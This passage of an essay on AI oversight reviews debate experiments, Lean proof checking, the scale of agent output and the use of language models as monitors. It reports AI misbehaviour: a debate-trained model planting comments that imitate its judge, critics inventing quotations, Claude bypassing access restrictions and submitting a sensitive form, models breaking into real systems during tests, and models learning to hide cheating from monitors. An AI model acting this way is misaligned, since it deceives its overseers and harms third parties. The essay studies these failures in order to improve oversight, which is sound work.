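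A lying debater may also become more persuasive with practice. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or fallacies, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong.

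The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average rhetorical trick probably has less effect than the ones they tested. But training would select for successful tricks in much the same way, with far more attempts to choose from.

A debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose one that also influences what the judge believes about something else. In doubly-efficient debate, for instance, Alice's predictions only have to be accurate to within a small margin. She can nudge each one up or down within it, and over many rounds the nudges can convey a lot of information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues suggest checking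 for errors that keep going in the same direction, which would limit this particular trick but give the judge more work.

### Debates with AI judges

Companies can't have people judge every debate during training, so they would probably have a weaker AI model judge most of them. Results with such judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop could be due to chance.

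*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models tested, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the output of the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

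Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked solutions much less often when they were given criticism, and tended to summarise it instead. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs, but developers could test a critic and a judge for both conditions before relying on them.

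The judge did just as well after hearing one criticism as after a full exchange of rebuttals. This is convenient for anyone who wants a method that takes less work, but it also means the experiment gives little evidence about the theory of debate, in which the judge can settle a long dispute because many rounds narrow it to one point.

None of the models in these experiments had been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained such a model at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite judged whether its answers were right. The researchers hid the true answers from the judge and used them only to measure progress.

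Without an opponent, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its scores kept rising while its real accuracy fell. When Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in the role of an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without debate. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%.

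The stability matters more than the extra two points. Developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose results don't get worse if they train too long. Debate also helped when the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, because the model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The researchers consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned bad aims in training might be harder to correct.

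But the critic had to keep its criticisms short. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also keeps a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit their judge unless developers restrict them.

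### When the debaters are far stronger

Supporters can point out that debate has worked in some of the cases where the judge was much weaker than the debaters. In one pair that Elasky and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, yet the judge's score rose by 14 points with debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that companies may never face a very large gap between judge and debater, because each generation of models could judge the next.

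Critics can reply that in both experiments the judge could check much of the work itself. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may still see that a proposed solution doesn't fit the examples. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone, so it was not much weaker than the model it supervised. The researchers warn that a human supervising a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways.

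*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines how the success of supervision changes as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model grows. It treats supervision as a contest between players with chess-style ratings, and applies this to debate and three other games. In each game, a model's rating depends on its general ability, but levels off if the model is too weak to play or has already mastered the game. According to Elasky and colleagues, supervision worked best in debate at a given rating gap, but it worked less well in all four games as the supervised model became stronger.

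Engels also studied chains of supervision, in which each model that passes becomes the supervisor of a stronger one. Such chains can help, but longer ones aren't always better. Suppose the rules of the game are worth 400 points to the supervisor, and the model to be supervised is 400 points stronger. By the usual chess rating formula, supervision succeeds half the time. If the supervisor instead checks an intermediate model, rated halfway between the two, and that model checks the stronger one, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four smaller steps, the figure falls to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. These numbers assume that a model which passes is trustworthy, and that the ratings mean the same thing for models nobody has built yet.

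A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to defend such assumptions in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), where training by debate helps to produce an honest system. As Elasky and colleagues explain, this requires debate to give trustworthy scores. The safety case also depends on assumptions about whether training settles on a good strategy, whether the models explore enough alternatives to find one, and whether they can succeed with obfuscated arguments.

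The experiments with AI judges bear mainly on the first of these requirements. They used problems whose answers the researchers already knew, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have scored the judges. But people need debate most for questions that nobody can answer independently, and on those nobody can check whether the judge has been persuaded of something false. Most of the debates were also short. Barnes and Christiano, however, had people follow arguments down through many levels, and they found obfuscation in those debates.

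## Human oversight at machine speed and volume

The patient overseer reads everything a machine proposes before any of it happens. A company that runs many AI agents can't do the same, even with a large staff. A thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce 50,000 tokens a second, or about 37,500 words, since a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through four words a second, so the company would need

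37,500 / 4 ≈ 9,400 people

who read without pause, just to keep up. If they worked 40-hour weeks, it would need about 39,000. One person who never slept would take almost 26 years to read a single day's output.

The estimate covers only reading. A reader who stops to test code or look up a fact falls behind immediately. Each agent writes as fast as nine people can read, so no single reader would follow any agent's work from start to finish. The estimate is too high for agents that spend much of their time waiting for a program to run or a web page to load, but halving it wouldn't make the plan practical.

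People can read a random sample instead, which works well for common faults. If a model invents a source in one task out of a thousand, reviewers who read 3,000 tasks have a 95% chance of finding a case. But if it does something disastrous in one task out of a million, reviewers who read 3,000 will miss it 99.7% of the time. To catch rare events, people need a way to check a lot of machine work by reading only a little. Debate is meant to do this by directing the judge to the disputed step, and mathematicians have a method that already works on a large scale.

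### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers solved or made progress on 372 of them. A referee who spent two weeks on each paper would need about 28 years to review them all. The day after posting the papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two dependent papers used.

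About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. These details come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

An ordinary mathematics paper leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, the computer has to build the whole proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Like Turing's clerk, the kernel can do this without understanding the theorem. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

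Checking code by running it can save years of reading. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 18 working years to read them. Buzzard checked the code by running it on a borrowed computer with 96 processor cores, because his own ran out of memory.

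People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this statement as well formed, though no valid proof of it can exist. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

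A valid proof can also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers from December about spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which that proof doesn't establish.

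Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to verify the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At a minute a line, someone could read them in about 93 hours, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

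The problem is smaller when the person who reads the formal statement also wrote the paper, because they already know what the statement should mean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separately written checker didn't have this bug, though Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a different bug in that checker. Researchers have also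 begun to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports such a proof for parts of it, and the work uncovered another bug.

These bugs justify care but not general distrust. The kernel is small and public, and it applies the same rules to every theorem, so years of work on that one program make every proof it checks more trustworthy.

Even a correct proof may leave people understanding very little. OpenAI's model found solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. Avigad and colleagues write that the Lean version of the proof leaves little doubt about the result, but that the ordinary-language version is mostly incomprehensible. They worry that a rush to formalise everything could fill libraries with proofs nobody uses. An incomprehensible proof is still good enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem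 is true.

### When the output is an action

Lean can check a proof because the theorem states exactly what the proof must establish. Nobody can specify as precisely what an agent should and shouldn't do on the internet. Programs can enforce some narrow rules, such as a spending limit, but whether a message is honest or a request is appropriate depends on facts about people that no list of definitions covers.

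Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of actions that Claude shouldn't have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

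A person who had seen the sensitive form before it went out could have stopped it. But it is hard to know which form to look at, because the thousand agents in the calculation above would write more than three billion words a day.

Tests with few runs are much easier to study. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). People can read 43 transcripts closely. But the testers had given the model internet access, and its actions had already affected real people and organisations. Reading the transcripts afterwards could not undo those effects.

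Ordinary software can also act faster than the people in charge of it can respond. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Orders reaching that server activated an old function that kept buying and selling because it couldn't tell when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

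Before the market opened, an automatic system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This activated the old function on those servers as well.

Any of Knight's staff could have understood a single trade, and given a week they could have worked out what had gone wrong. But they had to find the cause while the losses grew, and acting on their first guess made things worse. A program that stopped all trading once the firm's position passed a fixed limit would have helped far more than extra staff, because it could have acted as quickly as the trading software, before anyone had found the fault.

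### Models that read for people

A trading limit needs only a number, but noticing that an agent is about to submit a form it shouldn't requires interpreting what the agent is writing, so developers use language models as *monitors*. A program gives the monitor a record of what the agent has done, often including the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, and the monitor scores the record for signs of misbehaviour. A high score may block the action or alert a person, but no person sees most of the records.

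Anthropic used this method to look for past incidents after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

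At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 20,000 working years to read everything and about 380 to read only what the first scan had flagged. So monitors can do searches that people can't. But even a monitor that judges every transcript correctly can only catch incidents in the transcripts it is given. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found the fourth incident there, dating from January.

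How much a monitor can learn from an agent's written reasoning depends on whether that reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

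Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got more encouraging results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used GPT-4o to detect when a more capable model cheated on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

The two results are compatible. A model can pick up a hint without writing anything about it, but to plan how to cheat on a long task it may have to write down its intermediate steps, as Turing's forgetful clerk did. If so, written reasoning reveals more about complicated misbehaviour than about simple misbehaviour. METR (2026) found something similar when one of its researchers played the part of a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic. The researcher could fool the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost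 immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Models that can do more reasoning without writing it down will need fewer notes, and both of the 2025 experiments used models much weaker than today's.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Developers who want to rely on written reasoning therefore have to avoid rewarding models for how it looks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to such grading "quite a lot". This weakens the case for trusting that reasoning, though it doesn't show that the reasoning is misleading.

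A model can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the hacking incidents on poor security and on two faults in the models, one of which was motivated reasoning. A model whose motivated reasoning leads to a forbidden action may write down every step, and a monitor that finds the steps convincing will allow the action.

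### Why trust the monitor?

The patient overseer was believable because people could imagine a sensible person weighing each decision. A monitor replaces that person with a fast proxy that may lack their judgement. Mathematicians can trust Lean's kernel because it follows exact rules and is small enough for experts to study. But a monitor is usually a large language model, and nobody can inspect its billions of weights to confirm that it will recognise every harmful act.

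Developers can test a monitor by counting how many records of known misbehaviour it catches, but they also need to count its false alarms. For example, if ten out of a million daily records are harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. Checking them at five minutes each would keep about 100 people busy. Developers can raise the alarm threshold until one or two people can check every alarm, but the monitor will then miss more of the harmful records.

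Such tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody has thought of. The monitor may also share the blind spots of the model it monitors, especially if the same company trained both, since even different models tend to choose the same wrong answers. Somebody also has to make sure the checks are running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers (automatic filters) for chemical and biological weapons.

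The trustworthiness of monitors matters most when they find nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The first step was that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight. If so, serious misalignment would probably have left visible signs, and the company had seen none that it considered catastrophic.

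How much this proves depends on how often the checks would have caught a real problem. Suppose that, before looking, we thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerously misaligned. If the checks then find nothing, and they would have detected the problem with probability *c*, the chance falls to

0.1 × (1 − *c*) / (1 − 0.1*c*).

| Chance that the checks would detect the problem (*c*) | Chance of dangerous misalignment after they find nothing |
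|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A monitor reporting no problems is strong evidence of safety when its checks are good, but hardly any evidence otherwise, even if it has read billions of words. The report also includes Claude's review of its argument, which should carry little weight for anyone unsure whether to trust Claude.

People outside the company can still judge an argument of this kind, because one person can read the 186-page report in a few days. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate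 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If future models could cause a catastrophe, reassurance would have to rest on evidence that the monitoring works or that the models are aligned, and METR found that evidence lacking.

METR had reached a similar verdict about a different risk in May. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. The reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". A patient human reader is good at finding this sort of mistake if the document is short enough and contains the relevant facts.

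Reviewers may not get all the facts, however, and may not be free to share those they do get. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal version. In November METR published a further study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers outside the two organisations can't check METR's reasoning against that evidence, however much time they have.
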